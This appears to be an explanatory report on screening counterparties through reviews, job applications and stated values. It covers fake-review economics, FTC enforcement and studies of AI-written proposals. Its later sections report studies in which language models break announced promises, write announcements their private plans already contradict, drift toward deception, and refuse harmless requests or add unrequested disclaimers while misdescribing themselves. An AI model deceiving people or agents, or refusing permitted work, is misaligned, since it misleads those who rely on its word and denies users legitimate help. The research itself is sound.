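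Requiring reviewers to buy the product evidently isn't enough to prevent fake reviews when the seller can refund the purchase. Suppose a product sells for $20, costs $8 to make and deliver, and earns Amazon a $3 commission. Each refunded review then costs the seller $11, and fifty cost $550. At a profit of $9 per unit, the seller recovers the $550 after 62 extra sales.

Reviews still have some value. The ratings of manipulated products fell because later customers reported what they had received, so genuine reviews continued to track quality. On eBay, sellers with one complaint in a short record had more than three times the normal rate of problems. Shoppers also seem to make some allowance for fakes. Mayzlin and colleagues cite an earlier study of online bookshops, by two of them, in which buyers responded less to positive reviews than to negative ones. But this caution also hurts honest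 sellers, because buyers discount genuine praise as well as fake praise.

### Reviews written by AI

Language models make it almost free to write a convincing review, but writing one was already cheap. Mayzlin and colleagues found people on the website Fiverr offering to write hotel reviews for $5 each. At that price, the seven extra fakes in their estimate would have cost $35. An Amazon seller who uses a language model still has to refund the product and find a customer account to post from. AI writing therefore probably helps mimics most on sites where anyone can post and the remaining obstacles are creating new accounts and the risk of exposure.

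Language models also make fake reviews harder to recognise from their wording. In 2011 Ott and co-authors paid people to write fake five-star hotel reviews and trained software to tell them from truthful ones. The truthful reviews described space and layout more specifically. Mayzlin and colleagues objected that the hired writers had never visited the hotels, so a hotel employee's fakes might include such details. A language model given a floor plan and a few photographs might include them too.

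By 2025, people did no better than chance at telling genuine product reviews from machine-written ones. In Meng and colleagues' *Large Language Models as "Hidden Persuaders"*, participants were right 50.8% of the time, and language models did as badly or worse.

Software built to detect AI writing may do better. In 2025 Pangram, a company that sells such software, classified about 3% of the prominent Amazon reviews it examined as AI-written, and most of those carried Amazon's verified-purchase label. The figure leaves out any AI text the software missed. It also doesn't measure how many reviews are fake, because a real customer may use a chatbot to edit an honest review, and a paid reviewer may write a fake one without AI.

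For a screening agent, the wording of a review is weak evidence of whether a real customer wrote it. The agent would learn more from the reviewer's purchase history and the timing of the reviews. It could also check whether the same accounts keep praising unrelated products from the same seller.

### The American rule on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission's (FTC) rule on consumer reviews took effect in October 2024. According to Inside Privacy's *FTC Issues Warning Letters for Violations of Consumer Reviews Rule*, it bans fake reviews, reviews by insiders or relatives who don't disclose the connection, and payment for reviews that express a particular opinion. It also bars companies from suppressing negative reviews or misrepresenting measures of their influence on social media. The penalty can reach $53,088 per violation.

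The full penalty is large compared with what one fake review can earn. If a fake review brings in $50 of profit, a one-in-a-thousand chance of paying the full penalty is enough to make it unprofitable on average. Deterrence depends on whether sellers think the chance is that high.

Enforcement of the FTC's consumer review rule started slowly. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) counted only one case in which the FTC had alleged a violation by late December 2025. The FTC alleged that a company called Growth Cave used testimonials from people who did not disclose that they worked for it. In December 2025, the FTC also sent warning letters to ten companies it did not name. *FTC Consumer Review Rule Enforcement* (2026), by the law firm KJK, lists some of the conduct that prompted the letters, such as paying employees to solicit five-star reviews from friends and family.

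Inside Privacy's *FTC and DOJ Continue Focus on Consumer Reviews Rule* (2026) describes two later cases. The FTC settled with TruHeight, which sells supplements that are supposed to make children taller, and in May 2026 the Department of Justice filed a complaint against Premium Home Service. That company, which had no technicians of its own, allegedly created fake listings for local repair businesses, each with a local address and phone number, and then posted or bought five-star reviews for them. If the allegations are true, the company combined Sybil identities with fake ratings, and a customer comparing several local firms might have been looking at listings that all belonged to one company.

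In November 2026 the fashion retailer SHEIN agreed to pay $100 million to settle FTC claims, including claims that it had suppressed negative reviews (Newsroom America, 2026). Suppression can mislead a screening agent even when every review it reads is genuine.

The rule does not cover every misleading use of reviews. The FTC took action against Sitejabber, a review platform, for misrepresenting product reviews. According to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC Charges Consumer Review Platform with Misrepresenting Product Reviews*, the platform's conduct fell outside the rule, and the proposed order included no payment.

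The FTC has also retreated from regulating AI tools that can write reviews. A 2024 order banned Rytr from offering any AI service that generates customer reviews. According to a legal summary on Mondaq, the FTC later decided that its complaint had not met the legal requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. A seller who posts a fake review still breaks the rule, whatever tool produced the text, so enforcement depends on tracing sellers.

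### What customers can't see

Even if every review is genuine, ratings might give the screening agent little information about a supplier's values. A household that buys eggs knows whether they arrived on time and unbroken, but not how the hens live. A supplier that cages its hens can therefore deserve five stars for its deliveries. If mimics earn good ratings as often as suppliers whose values match the household's, the chance of a match stays at the base rate even after ten thousand ratings.

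Ratings become more informative if even a few customers can find out how the hens live. Suppose one customer in 200 does, perhaps by visiting the farm, and posts a complaint if the supplier has lied. A mimic then has a 90% chance of completing 20 orders without such a complaint, but only an 8% chance of completing 500. With a base rate of 0.5, a clean record raises the chance of a match to 0.53 after 20 orders and to 0.92 after 500. If only half of the customers who discover the lie report it, the chance of a match after 500 orders is 0.78.

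Customers often keep quiet. Resnick and colleagues cite earlier findings that about half of eBay's buyers left feedback and that only 1% of the ratings sellers received were negative. eBay's founder had urged users to leave negative ratings when sellers deserved them, apparently because many users feared retaliation. One buyer told Friedman and Resnick that after a deal went wrong, the seller refunded him more than the purchase price and asked him not to post a negative comment. AI agents could leave feedback after every deal without being embarrassed to complain, but their owners might still accept a refund in exchange for not posting a negative comment.

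Most ratings also come from deals where the seller had little to gain by cheating. A supplier that cheats only when the gain is large will behave like an honest one while selling hundreds of boxes of eggs, and then cheat on its first supermarket contract. AI sellers in simulated markets have also exploited good ratings. A screening agent can limit this risk by giving more weight to ratings from deals as large as the one it is considering.

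A screening agent can also search reviews for times when the supplier could have profited by behaving badly and chose not to. For example, a customer might mention that the supplier reported a labelling mistake on its eggs that nobody else had noticed, and refunded everyone who had bought them. If the customer is real, this is stronger evidence of the supplier's values than a hundred punctual deliveries.

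## Job applications on Freelancer.com after writing became cheap

On Freelancer.com, a marketplace for short remote jobs, workers apply with a price and a short written proposal. A new freelancer has no reviews, so a good proposal may be the only way to stand out. Tailoring the proposal to the job used to take some reading and thought, so a tailored proposal signaled at least a little effort. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a worker could get one in seconds.

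Galdin and Silbert (2025), in *Making Talk Cheap*, examined how employers reacted. Their data cover about 61,000 coding jobs posted between January 2021 and July 2024, with budgets of $30 to $250, and the 2.7 million applications they received. The data include each proposal and bid, who got the job, and how the employer rated the work. They usually also include how long a worker took between opening the job post and applying, which averaged about a minute and a half before ChatGPT.

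A language model scored proposals on nine points to measure tailoring. Five were about the particular job, such as whether the worker had read the details, understood the goal and avoided boilerplate, and four were about relevant skills, experience, clear English and a professional tone. The five job-specific points counted double, and a proposal scored zero on them if it was almost identical to another by the same worker. Total scores ran from 0 to 18. In a small check, the model's scores were at least as close to a human reader's as two human readers' scores were to each other.

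### What employers paid for

Before ChatGPT, raising a proposal's score by one standard deviation improved a worker's chance of getting the job as much as cutting the bid by $25.67. From late March 2024, the same increase helped only as much as a $14.85 cut. The earlier premium was for tailoring, since employers showed no detectable willingness to pay for the four general points.

Employers had good reason to value tailoring. The same worker scored higher on proposals that took longer. Among proposals with the same score, hired workers who had spent twice as long on theirs were about 3.5 percentage points more likely to finish the job with a five-star rating. The score was therefore useful largely because it indicated effort that employers couldn't see.

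In April 2023, Freelancer.com added a tool that writes a proposal at the click of a button. Proposals written with it averaged 11.9 points, compared with 5.2 for proposals before ChatGPT. Among the AI-written proposals, those that took longer scored lower, so a high score was no longer a sign of effort. Scores also stopped predicting which hired workers would do well, although the time workers spent on their proposals still did.

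Proposal scores varied more than before. Employers could still tell a tailored proposal from a generic one, but they could learn little about the worker from the difference.

The timing suggests that AI caused the change. Before ChatGPT, three extra points were associated with a 30–40% higher chance of getting the job, among applications that the employer seems to have considered. That advantage began to shrink soon after ChatGPT's release and fell to about 10% after the platform introduced its own tool. But other things changed over the same period. The average number of applications per job rose from 29 before ChatGPT's release to 63 after it, which would have changed how employers read them in any case.

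### Who would get hired if proposals told employers nothing

Galdin and Silbert couldn't observe workers' ability, so they needed a model to estimate whether employers ended up with worse workers. They estimated it using only data from before ChatGPT. In the model, as in Spence's, able workers find it easier to produce the signal. Each worker chooses a bid and an amount of effort, knowing how both affect the chance of getting the job. Galdin and Silbert inferred each worker's ability and cost of doing the job by finding the values that would make those choices sensible.

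By their estimate, employers would pay $52 more for a worker one standard deviation more able. Proposals were a fairly good guide to ability, with a correlation of 0.55. The other things employers could see, such as a worker's reputation and country, explained only about 3% of the variation in ability. More able workers also tended to have somewhat higher costs, so they couldn't easily win jobs by bidding less.

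They then simulated the same market with bids but no informative proposals.

| Workers | Simulated change in the chance of getting hired |
|---|---|
| Most able fifth | −19% |
| Most able fifth who are also in the costliest fifth | −24% |
| Least able fifth | +14% |
| Least able fifth who are also in the costliest fifth | +39% |

Employers end up less than 1% better off in this simulation. They hire less able workers, but the average winning bid falls from $108 to $103, which makes up for it. Workers as a group lose 4% of their gains from the market, and the able ones lose the most because they can no longer prove that they are worth a higher price.

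Nobody has observed these changes in hiring. The simulation makes proposals completely uninformative, but real employers in 2024 still gave them some weight. It also gives employers no new way to check applicants. The model uses effort to estimate ability, so it would rate a skilled worker who rarely puts effort into proposals as less able. The direction of the result seems more reliable than the exact percentages.

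In the Tuck School of Business article *What Happens to Hiring When AI Writes Job Applications?*, Galdin suggests that employers hire someone for the first 10% of a job before offering them the rest. The article also predicts more live interviews and tests, especially for valuable jobs, and more emphasis on past work.

### The platform's own writing tool

In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied the launch of Freelancer.com's writing tool using about 5.5 million applications for web-programming and internet-marketing jobs between January and September 2023. Only workers on certain membership plans could use the tool, and employers couldn't see who had used it.

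That allowed a *difference-in-differences* design, which compares how outcomes changed over the same period for workers with and without access. Changes that affected both groups equally cancel out. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a month before the launch, and it may have affected the two groups differently. Cui and colleagues allowed for that, but had to assume that GPT-4's effect had levelled off by the time the tool launched.

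The study measured tailoring by how many distinctive words a letter shared with the job post. Using the tool raised this measure by 1.36 standard deviations. It also raised the chance of a callback, meaning a private chat with the employer, by 3.6 percentage points from a base of 7%. The callback result is statistically weaker, and the effect of having access faded after two months. Some of the extra callbacks may also have been taken from workers without the tool, who were competing for the same jobs.

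The link between tailoring and callbacks weakened by 51% across all applications, and the link with job offers by 79%, although workers had used the tool for only about 17% of letters. Even limited use can have a large effect. Suppose 100 people apply for a job and 20 of them are able. Without the tool, 15 able applicants and 10 others write tailored letters, so 60% of tailored letters come from able applicants. Then 15 of the remaining applicants use the tool, 1 of them able and 14 not. Now 16 of the 40 tailored letters, or 40%, come from able applicants. A tailored letter used to raise the chance that an applicant was able by 40 percentage points, from 20% to 60%, and now raises it by only 20. Applicants who wrote their own letters also lose out, because the employer can't tell which letters those are.

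Employers gave more weight to the platform's ranking of applicants, which depends on past reviews. A worker's rank became about 5% more predictive of an interview, but no more predictive of an offer. That shift favours established workers over newcomers, who already have to establish themselves where reputation matters.

Most users of the tool barely edited its drafts, submitting more than three quarters of the AI-drafted letters within a minute. When the same worker spent longer on a draft, the letter was more likely to win the job, but workers may have put more effort into applications for jobs that suited them.

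### Better letters without more interviews

*Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with cover letters for full-time jobs. In the first, 137 students at Tilburg and Utrecht universities each wrote to one of four large companies, including Philips and PwC. The researchers gave half of the students, chosen at random, access to ChatGPT 3.5 and a short guide to using it. Two recruiters from that company then graded each application without knowing who had used AI.

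Letters by students with ChatGPT scored 0.22 standard deviations higher, a difference significant only at the 10% level. The weakest letters improved most. Recruiters were not detectably more willing to interview these students, but the estimate was positive and imprecise, so a modest benefit remains possible.

The reason seems to be that ChatGPT improved the introduction and closing, while recruiters' willingness to interview depended mainly on the applicant's motivation and the letter's clarity. Students often asked for help with the motivation section, but recruiters didn't rate it significantly higher. ChatGPT cut grammatical errors by more than a third but used longer words, which made the letters harder to read.

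In the second experiment, 401 recruiters graded some of the same letters. Some recruiters knew which letters involved AI, and the rest knew only that some did. The first group gave better ratings to strong letters that students had written without help, and was more likely to invite those students to the next stage. The second group did no better than chance at telling which letters involved AI.

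Abbas Nejad and colleagues also had ChatGPT grade the letters from the first experiment. They report that it consistently gave higher scores to the letters it had helped write, although nobody had told it which ones they were. A screening agent that judges counterparties by their writing could have the same bias, and a mimic could exploit it by writing with the model the agent uses.

### Where the studies disagree

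Cui and colleagues and the Dutch experiments both found that AI helped weaker writers most, which narrows the gap in writing quality that employers rely on. Their results differ on whether a better letter leads to an interview. This may be partly because freelance employers sift through dozens of short proposals, while the Dutch recruiters graded every letter section by section. The timing also differed. The benefit on Freelancer.com came in the first two months of a new tool, whereas the Dutch students wrote their letters in spring 2024, by which time recruiters knew that many applicants used AI.

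Cui and colleagues also found no visible change in the share of jobs that employers filled or that workers completed. In Galdin and Silbert's simulation, the share of jobs filled barely changes either, falling from 40.9% to 40.2%. The simulation does show a change in who fills the jobs, which Cui and colleagues didn't measure. They think past reviews partly replaced cover letters as a signal, but Galdin and Silbert's estimates suggest that reviews are a poor substitute because they reveal so little of what the proposals revealed.

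Applicants' use of AI can make screening more or less accurate. *Game theory of academic effort and hiring in the age of AI* (2026) cites research that found both effects, in different circumstances, among people seeking jobs or startup investment. According to *Screening AI-equipped applicants* (2026), the result depends on how AI changes the signals of applicants with different levels of expertise.

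### When the price of the tool decides what a letter reveals

These studies take the writing tool as given, while *The Market for AI-Assisted Signaling* (Vaccari, 2026) models the company that sells it. In the model, each applicant is either able or less able, and knows which. Applicants can submit an *artifact*, such as a cover letter, which AI can help produce. They can also provide a *hard signal*, such as a supervised work trial, which they must complete without AI. The employer sees both signals but not who used AI, and rates each applicant at the average ability of everyone who sends the same signals.

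Suppose that half the applicants are able, that no trials are available, and that being rated able rather than less able is worth 10 units of effort to any applicant. When applicants write letters by hand, each unit of letter quality takes an able applicant 1 unit of effort and a less able applicant 2. A letter of quality 5 then identifies the able applicants, because it takes them 5 units of effort but would take a less able applicant 10, which is as much as they could gain.

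Now a company offers a writing tool that produces up to 10 units of quality for a membership fee of 3 plus 0.3 per unit. Checking and editing the output costs an able applicant 0.1 per unit and a less able applicant 0.2. Each applicant uses whichever method is cheaper.

| Quality of the letter | Cost to an able applicant | Cost to a less able applicant | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
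| 5 | 5 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| 11 | 8 | 10 | 2 |

A letter of quality 5 no longer separates able applicants from less able ones, because a less able applicant can now produce one at a cost of 5.5. To stand out, an able applicant now needs a letter of quality 11, which costs 8. The employer learns the same thing as before, but each able applicant's cost is 3 higher.

The two groups may also pool. Suppose everyone submits a letter of quality 2 and the employer rates them all as average, which is worth 5 more to an applicant than being rated less able. That letter costs a less able applicant 4 and an able one 2, so both are willing to write it. A slightly better letter gives the employer no reason to infer ability, because going from quality 2 to 5 costs an able applicant 3 more and a less able one only 1.5 more. A better letter becomes convincing only above quality 11, where it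 costs an able applicant at least 6 more for a gain of 5. Able applicants therefore stay in the pool and write by hand, while the less able use the tool to match them.

Competition between sellers can break up the pool. If two companies offered the same tool, they would drop the membership fee and charge only the cost of computing. If that cost is 0.3 per unit, each improvement to a letter costs a less able applicant more than an able one, so better letters are informative again. But able applicants then need letters of quality 12.5, at a cost of 6.5, more than their letters cost them before the tool existed. If the tool is expensive to develop, a second company may never enter the market.

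Work trials can avoid all this if they are long enough. Suppose a trial takes a less able applicant five times as much effort as an able one. A trial that would take the less able 10 units of effort takes the able only 2, and it separates the groups without a letter.

A trial that falls a little short of deterring imitation can leave the employer knowing less than no trial would. In Vaccari's example, 95% of applicants are able. Without trials, the company that sells the letter-writing tool does best by selling to able applicants, who need impressive letters to stand out, and the employer can tell who is able. Then a rule requires employers to offer trials that provide up to 90% of the deterrent needed. Able applicants now need much less from their letters, so the company earns little by selling to them. It redesigns and reprices the tool to suit less able applicants instead. Everyone completes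 the full trial and submits the same modest letter, so the employer knows only that 95% of applicants are able.

Vaccari chose the example's numbers to prove that this can happen, and only one company in it sells the tool. An employer that foresaw the result wouldn't offer such trials. Still, a screening agent that tightens its checks should expect that the companies helping counterparties pass them will adapt too.

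### Stated values were never expensive to write

A tailored proposal was informative because it took effort that abler workers found easier. The egg supplier's promise to put hens first took no effort even before language models, so AI can't have reduced the effort behind it. The fall in what employers would pay for tailoring therefore doesn't measure how much less a screening agent should now trust stated values, which may have deserved little trust to begin with.

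For stated values, the bigger change is probably that a mimic can reach more buyers and match each one more closely. A person who spent a minute and a half on each message would need about 25 hours to write individually to 1,000 buyers, a limit that hardly applies to an AI seller. A reply that addressed a household's particular concern, such as beak trimming, used to show that the supplier had made at least some effort for that buyer. AI removes that evidence, as it did with tailored proposals.

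In the Dutch experiment, ChatGPT didn't noticeably improve the motivation section of cover letters, which is the part closest to stated values. The students used a free model from early 2024, and a current one would probably do better, so the result is only weak evidence that sincere motives are harder to imitate than competence.

AI can still make statements more useful when the sender has no reason to exaggerate. Galdin and Silbert point out that where jobs are plentiful, workers could use AI to explain what kinds of work they want, as Sally could when the wrong job would have made her miserable. Where many applicants compete for each job, they use AI to look as good as possible.

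The remedies for hiring also work less well when screening for values. A programmer can't fake skill in a live test, but a supplier that normally neglects its hens can look after them properly during a trial order. The trial shows that the supplier can meet the buyer's standard, but not that it will keep meeting it once the buyer stops checking.

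## What language models say they value and how they act

An AI agent can misstate its own values without anyone having tried to deceive. If a household's agent asks a language model whether it puts honesty before profit, the model gives the answer its training makes likely, and it may have no knowledge of whether that answer is true. An egg supplier that falsely promises cage-free eggs, by contrast, is lying, because it knows whether its hens live in cages.

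Errors like this can make a signal as useless as mimics can. Suppose half of all counterparties match, and 90% of those say they care about animal welfare. Suppose 70% of the others say so too, because most models describe themselves that way. Out of 100 counterparties, 45 that match and 35 that don't will then make the claim, so the chance that a claimant matches is 0.56, below the minimum of 0.6 that the household needed in the egg example.

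### Values on a questionnaire and values in a choice

*Knowing But Not Doing* (Huang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) compared what ten language models said they valued with what they chose. The models first completed a standard psychological questionnaire, rating how much each of 40 short portraits of people was "like me". The ratings give scores for ten basic values, such as benevolence, security and power.

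The models then answered VALACT-15K, a set of 15,000 multiple-choice questions based on 3,000 Reddit posts, mostly from people seeking advice. Each question offers four actions, each written to express a different value. In one post, a parent is upset that their ex is taking their three-year-old to a new partner's house without discussing it first. The options include insisting on a say in all such plans and focusing on how much the boy will enjoy a bouncy castle.

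Counting how often a model picks each value gives a second set of ten scores. If models chose as they described themselves, the two sets would correlate at close to 1. The average correlation was 0.32 for the models and 0.41 for 47 American participants who did both tests. The questionnaire therefore accounted for about a tenth of the variation in the models' choices and a sixth in people's (the squares of those correlations).

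Part of the gap probably comes from the tests themselves. When people saw the same scenario twice, they gave the same answer only 69% of the time, so even a sincere person's scores would not have matched exactly. A model that cares little for tradition might also recommend the traditional option because it suits the case. The models only picked options from a list, so the study doesn't show what they would do as agents with money to spend.

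The ten models also made almost identical choices, with correlations of at least 0.99 between every pair, while correlations between people ranged from −0.79 to 0.98. The models date from 2024 and 2025. If newer ones are as alike, a screening agent would learn little about a counterparty's values from knowing which model it runs on. Differences between counterparties would come mainly from their owners' instructions. When Huang and colleagues told four of the models to pick the option that best fitted a named value, the models chose correctly 88.7% of the time on average. They did slightly worse when told to answer as a person who strongly held that value.

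### Claims of altruism

Andric (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Walk Their Talk?*, studied one value, altruism, in 24 models. The models rated themselves on 15 statements on a scale from 1 to 7, and the average was 5.65, which Andric converts to 77.5%. They also answered 17 dilemmas, such as whether a friend with $100 should keep it all or donate it all. They answered each dilemma three times and picked the altruistic option 65.6% of the time.

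The 12-point difference is hard to interpret because 77.5% is a position on a rating scale and 65.6% is a share of choices. A self-rating of 5.65 out of 7 isn't a prediction that the model will choose the altruistic option 77.5% of the time. Harder dilemmas would have lowered the share of altruistic choices even if the models were the same. The prompts also asked for advice to a friend, so the models were recommending generosity at the friend's expense.

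Comparing the models with each other avoids the problem of mismatched scales. If self-ratings were informative, the models that claimed the most altruism would also make altruistic choices most often. The correlation between claimed altruism and altruistic choices was 0.36, but with so few models the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.04 to 0.66, so the self-ratings could be fairly informative or not informative at all.

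Some models' self-ratings would have misled a screening agent. Grok 4 Fast rated its altruism at 89% but chose the altruistic option 56% of the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated its altruism at 81% and chose the altruistic option 85% of the time, more than any other model. An agent that required a self-rating of at least 85% would have accepted Grok and rejected Claude.

### A questionnaire written for language models

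Questionnaires designed for people may fit language models badly. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (Contreras, 2026) therefore introduces 300 questions about things that language models do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers nobody asked for. Each of 25 models answered every question 30 times. The answers were very consistent and fell into five traits, including guardedness and verbosity. The models then responded to 20 ordinary user prompts, and 151 people rated a sample of the responses for the same traits.

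The models' descriptions of themselves barely predicted those ratings, with an average correlation of 0.09. The raters weren't just guessing, since their ratings had an average correlation of 0.51 with those of three language models acting as judges. People rated guardedness more reliably than any other trait, yet their ratings of it had a correlation of −0.14 with the models' own descriptions. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than average, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average. Verbosity had the highest correlation, at 0.40, although even that estimate is compatible with no relationship.

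A model can therefore describe itself the same way every time and still be wrong. A screening agent that asks a counterparty the same question thirty times learns only that the counterparty keeps giving the same answer. These traits are closer to style than to values, but style should, if anything, be easier to describe accurately.

Contreras also found a possible problem with using language models as judges. On responsiveness, which covers adapting to and engaging with users, the models' self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the judges' ratings but only 0.18 with people's. The difference was only just statistically significant, in a single test. If it replicates, a screening agent that reads samples of a counterparty's work might rate them as matching the counterparty's self-description when a human reader would not.

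The gap between models' words and choices also depends on how researchers ask, so no single figure for it is likely to hold across tests. According to *Mind the Gap* (2026), models' stated values agree better with their forced choices if they can say they have no preference when stating their values. If they can also stay neutral in the concrete scenarios, many models answer "depends" every time, and the correlation falls to about zero or below.

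### Why the description and the conduct differ

Andric suggests that training may reward models for expressing kind values but not for acting on them. Contreras also suggests that the later stages of training teach a model to present itself as a helpful assistant without making its behavior match. This seems plausible, because someone who grades a conversation can see how a model describes itself but rarely what it would do in a different task. However, neither study compared models before and after this training. Andric also mentions a simpler possibility, that models tend to agree with flattering statements about themselves.

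If training causes these errors, a penalty for false statements would reduce them only if it gave owners a reason to test their agents and correct the descriptions. An owner has little reason to test an agent that wins business by describing itself too favorably.

A screening agent with access to a counterparty's past decisions would probably learn more from them than from the reasons the counterparty gave. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026), language models chose between pairs of options, such as two drugs that differed in efficacy, safety and other attributes. A simple statistical model fitted to their earlier choices correctly predicted about 80% of new ones. But the attribute that a language model named as most important matched the one that best explained its choice only about 61% of the time, though some of those mismatches may be errors by the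 statistical model.

*AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) goes further by making models carry out the tasks they choose. It found broadly similar preferences across 20 models, but these concerned kinds of work, such as explaining concepts, not how to treat others.

### Breaking promises that someone else wrote

*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether nine models would stick to the actions they announced in six games with three to five players. In one game, each player has 5 tokens and can put any number of them into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. With three players, a player who announces 5 tokens but contributes none gains 2.5 tokens, and each of the others loses 2.5. Across all the games, the models departed from their announcements in 56.6% of scenarios, with rates ranging from 29% for Qwen3-30B to 68% for Gemini 3 Flash.

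The researchers assigned these announcements so that every model would face the same temptations. The prompt told each model what it had "publicly announced" and instructed it to maximise its own outcome. The result therefore can't show how often models make promises they don't intend to keep, since a model with a free choice might have announced what it planned to do. Shi and colleagues argue that models that break assigned promises would probably break their own too, but that doesn't follow, because a model may give less weight to a promise it had no part in making.

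Some models seem to have ignored their announcements altogether. GPT-5-mini deviated from its announcement about 50% of the time in games with two possible actions and 83% of the time in games with six. If the researchers assigned each action equally often, a player that ignored its announcement would deviate at these rates, because its choice would match the announcement by chance one time in two or one time in six. The written reasoning of most models usually showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise, which fits this explanation.

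Many of the deviations also harmed nobody. In another game, the reward depends on the lowest effort in the group, and each unit of effort lowers a player's own payoff by 2. If one player has announced an effort of 2, another who announced 5 can drop to 2 and gain 6 without making the group worse off. Models took 72.9% of the chances to gain without harming the group and 38.4% of the chances to gain at the group's expense. The lower figure matters more to a screening agent because it is closer to the risk of being cheated.

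Non-binding messages can also help models cooperate. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026), small open models played repeated two-player games, with or without a one-sentence message before each move. With messages, the models changed their action between rounds 19% of the time, compared with 64% without, and mutual cooperation became more common. The study didn't measure whether the messages were true. Without messages, two of the models mostly alternated between their two actions, even in games where one action was always better, so the messages may have made the models' play more consistent without creating any trust.

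### Ten rounds with partners who remember

In *When Agents Lie* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), the models wrote their own announcements. Groups of five agents, built on GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, played the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, an agent wrote a private plan, made a public announcement and then acted. Afterwards it saw what everyone had done and gave each of the others a trust score, which the researchers included in its next prompt.

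Remembering had no consistent effect. The table shows how often agents broke their announcements in groups of five that all ran on the same model.

| Model and game | First round | Later rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, splitting a restaurant bill | 100% | 6% in the next round, then 12–28% |
| GPT, splitting a restaurant bill | 90–100% | 90–100% |
| GPT, contributing to a shared pool | 97–100% | 1% in the ninth round |
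| Claude, fishing in a shared lake | 95% | 41% by the end |
| GPT, volunteering for a costly task | 10% | 33–38% by the fifth round |

In the conditions with the most broken announcements, the agent's private plan already described the breach in more than 90% of cases. These announcements were therefore false when the agents made them, unlike the assigned promises in the one-shot games. The private plans are also model-generated text, so they may not reveal what determined the model's choice.

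In the restaurant game, agents can become honest without becoming cooperative. Five diners split the bill equally, and each orders either a cheap dish, worth 5 and costing 2, or an expensive one, worth 10 and costing 8. Each diner nets 3 if everyone orders the cheap dish and 2 if everyone orders the expensive one. But a diner who switches to the expensive dish gets 5 more in enjoyment and pays only a fifth of the extra 6, so a diner always gains by switching.

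When the researchers mixed Claude and GPT agents, nearly all of them began by saying they would order the cheap dish and then ordering the expensive one. Within a few rounds, they were truthfully saying they would order the expensive dish. Trust scores rose from about 1.3 to 4 out of 5, but every agent still earned 2.

An honest warning like this would help a screening agent, which could then eat with someone else. But if agents lost partners by admitting what they planned to order, they would have a reason to start lying again. No agent in the experiment could choose or leave its group, so their honesty may depend on there being no screening.

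Llama agents fared badly in mixed groups because they acted as if announcements were commitments. A single Llama agent among four Claude agents earned 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62 each. The gap persisted over the ten rounds, even though the Llama agent saw what the others ordered each time. In groups made up only of Llama agents, broken announcements did no harm, because the agents mostly announced the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one, earning 2.99 each.

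A screening agent that deals with strangers has to rely on others' experience of them. *CoopEval* (2026) found that a reputation system sustained cooperation among language models significantly less well than repeated play with the same partner. Giving the models fuller information about a partner's past did slightly more harm than good.

Records of past statements helped more in Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*. In the paper's game, agents build up industry and armies while drawing on shared natural resources, and they can declare in advance whom they will attack. Some agents made false declarations even without permission to lie, and permission mainly added bluffs and diversions. Agents used less of the shared resources when they could see how well their neighbours' past declarations matched their actions. They also used less when they knew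 how much was left.

Agents can also learn to deceive from experience. According to *Evolving Deception* (2026), agents that adapted while competing for bids drifted towards deceptive strategies, although nobody had told them to. A counterparty that starts out honest may therefore become deceptive if it keeps adapting to win business.

### Choosing a partner from a personality profile

*Not Birds of a Feather* (Wang, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) examined how an AI agent chooses among counterparties that differ only in their profiles. In 375 trials in July 2026, a host agent received a task and chose one of six candidates to work with. Five profiles each stressed a single personality trait, and the sixth was balanced. Hosts and candidates ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, and the host's prompt described the candidates as equally capable.

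In the first 150 trials, the host had no personality of its own. It matched candidates to tasks by stereotype, choosing the open-minded candidate for all 30 creative tasks and the conscientious one for nearly all the planning and problem-solving tasks. It chose the anxious, vigilant candidate for about a third of the analytical tasks, usually because it expected that candidate to spot flaws. No host chose the agreeable candidate in any of the 375 trials, although agreeable people tend to make human teams work slightly better.

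In the other 225 trials, the host had one of the five marked personalities itself, and one candidate always shared it.

| Personality | Chosen by hosts with no personality | Chosen by hosts with the same personality |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientious | 68.7% | 28.9% |
| Open | 22.0% | 24.4% |
| Neurotic | 9.3% | 2.2% |
| Extraverted | 0% | 0% |
| Agreeable | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 20.0% | 11.1% |

Hosts chose a candidate like themselves 11.1% of the time, less than the 16.7% expected from random choice. Wang and colleagues suggest that task stereotypes alone might explain this, because hardly any hosts, even sociable ones, pick the sociable candidates. The averages in the table count against that explanation, because hosts that ignored their own personality and followed only the stereotypes would have chosen their own type 20% of the time. Most of the shortfall comes from conscientious hosts,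 which often recruited a vigilant or imaginative partner to supply what they lacked.

A self-description can change which candidate an agent chooses. A few sentences raised one candidate's share of creative tasks from 0% to 100%, even though the prompt said all the candidates were equally able. A mimic could write such sentences just as easily, and with a host like this one, it would do better to call itself disciplined than kind.

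The experiment doesn't show whether agents look for value fit by default, because the profiles described working styles rather than values. A conscientious planner and an imaginative one can have the same values. The host and partner also shared a goal, so the host didn't have to worry about conflicting aims and had good reason to want a partner with different strengths. A household's agent choosing an egg supplier does have to worry about conflicting aims, because the supplier can profit by cutting corners. The wording may also have affected the results, because the agreeable candidate's profile warned that it was reluctant to voice disagreement, which is a drawback in a colleague who is supposed to check the host's work.

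Agents sometimes favour others like themselves when a label is almost all the information they have. Mehdizadeh and Hilbert (2025), in *Homophily-induced Emergence of Biased Structures in LLM-based Multi-Agent AI Systems*, asked four smaller models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku, to join a growing social network. The prompt gave the newcomer one attribute, such as being liberal or conservative, and listed some existing members, each with the same kind of label and a number of connections. The newcomers tended to link to similar members, and political and religious labels divided the networks most.

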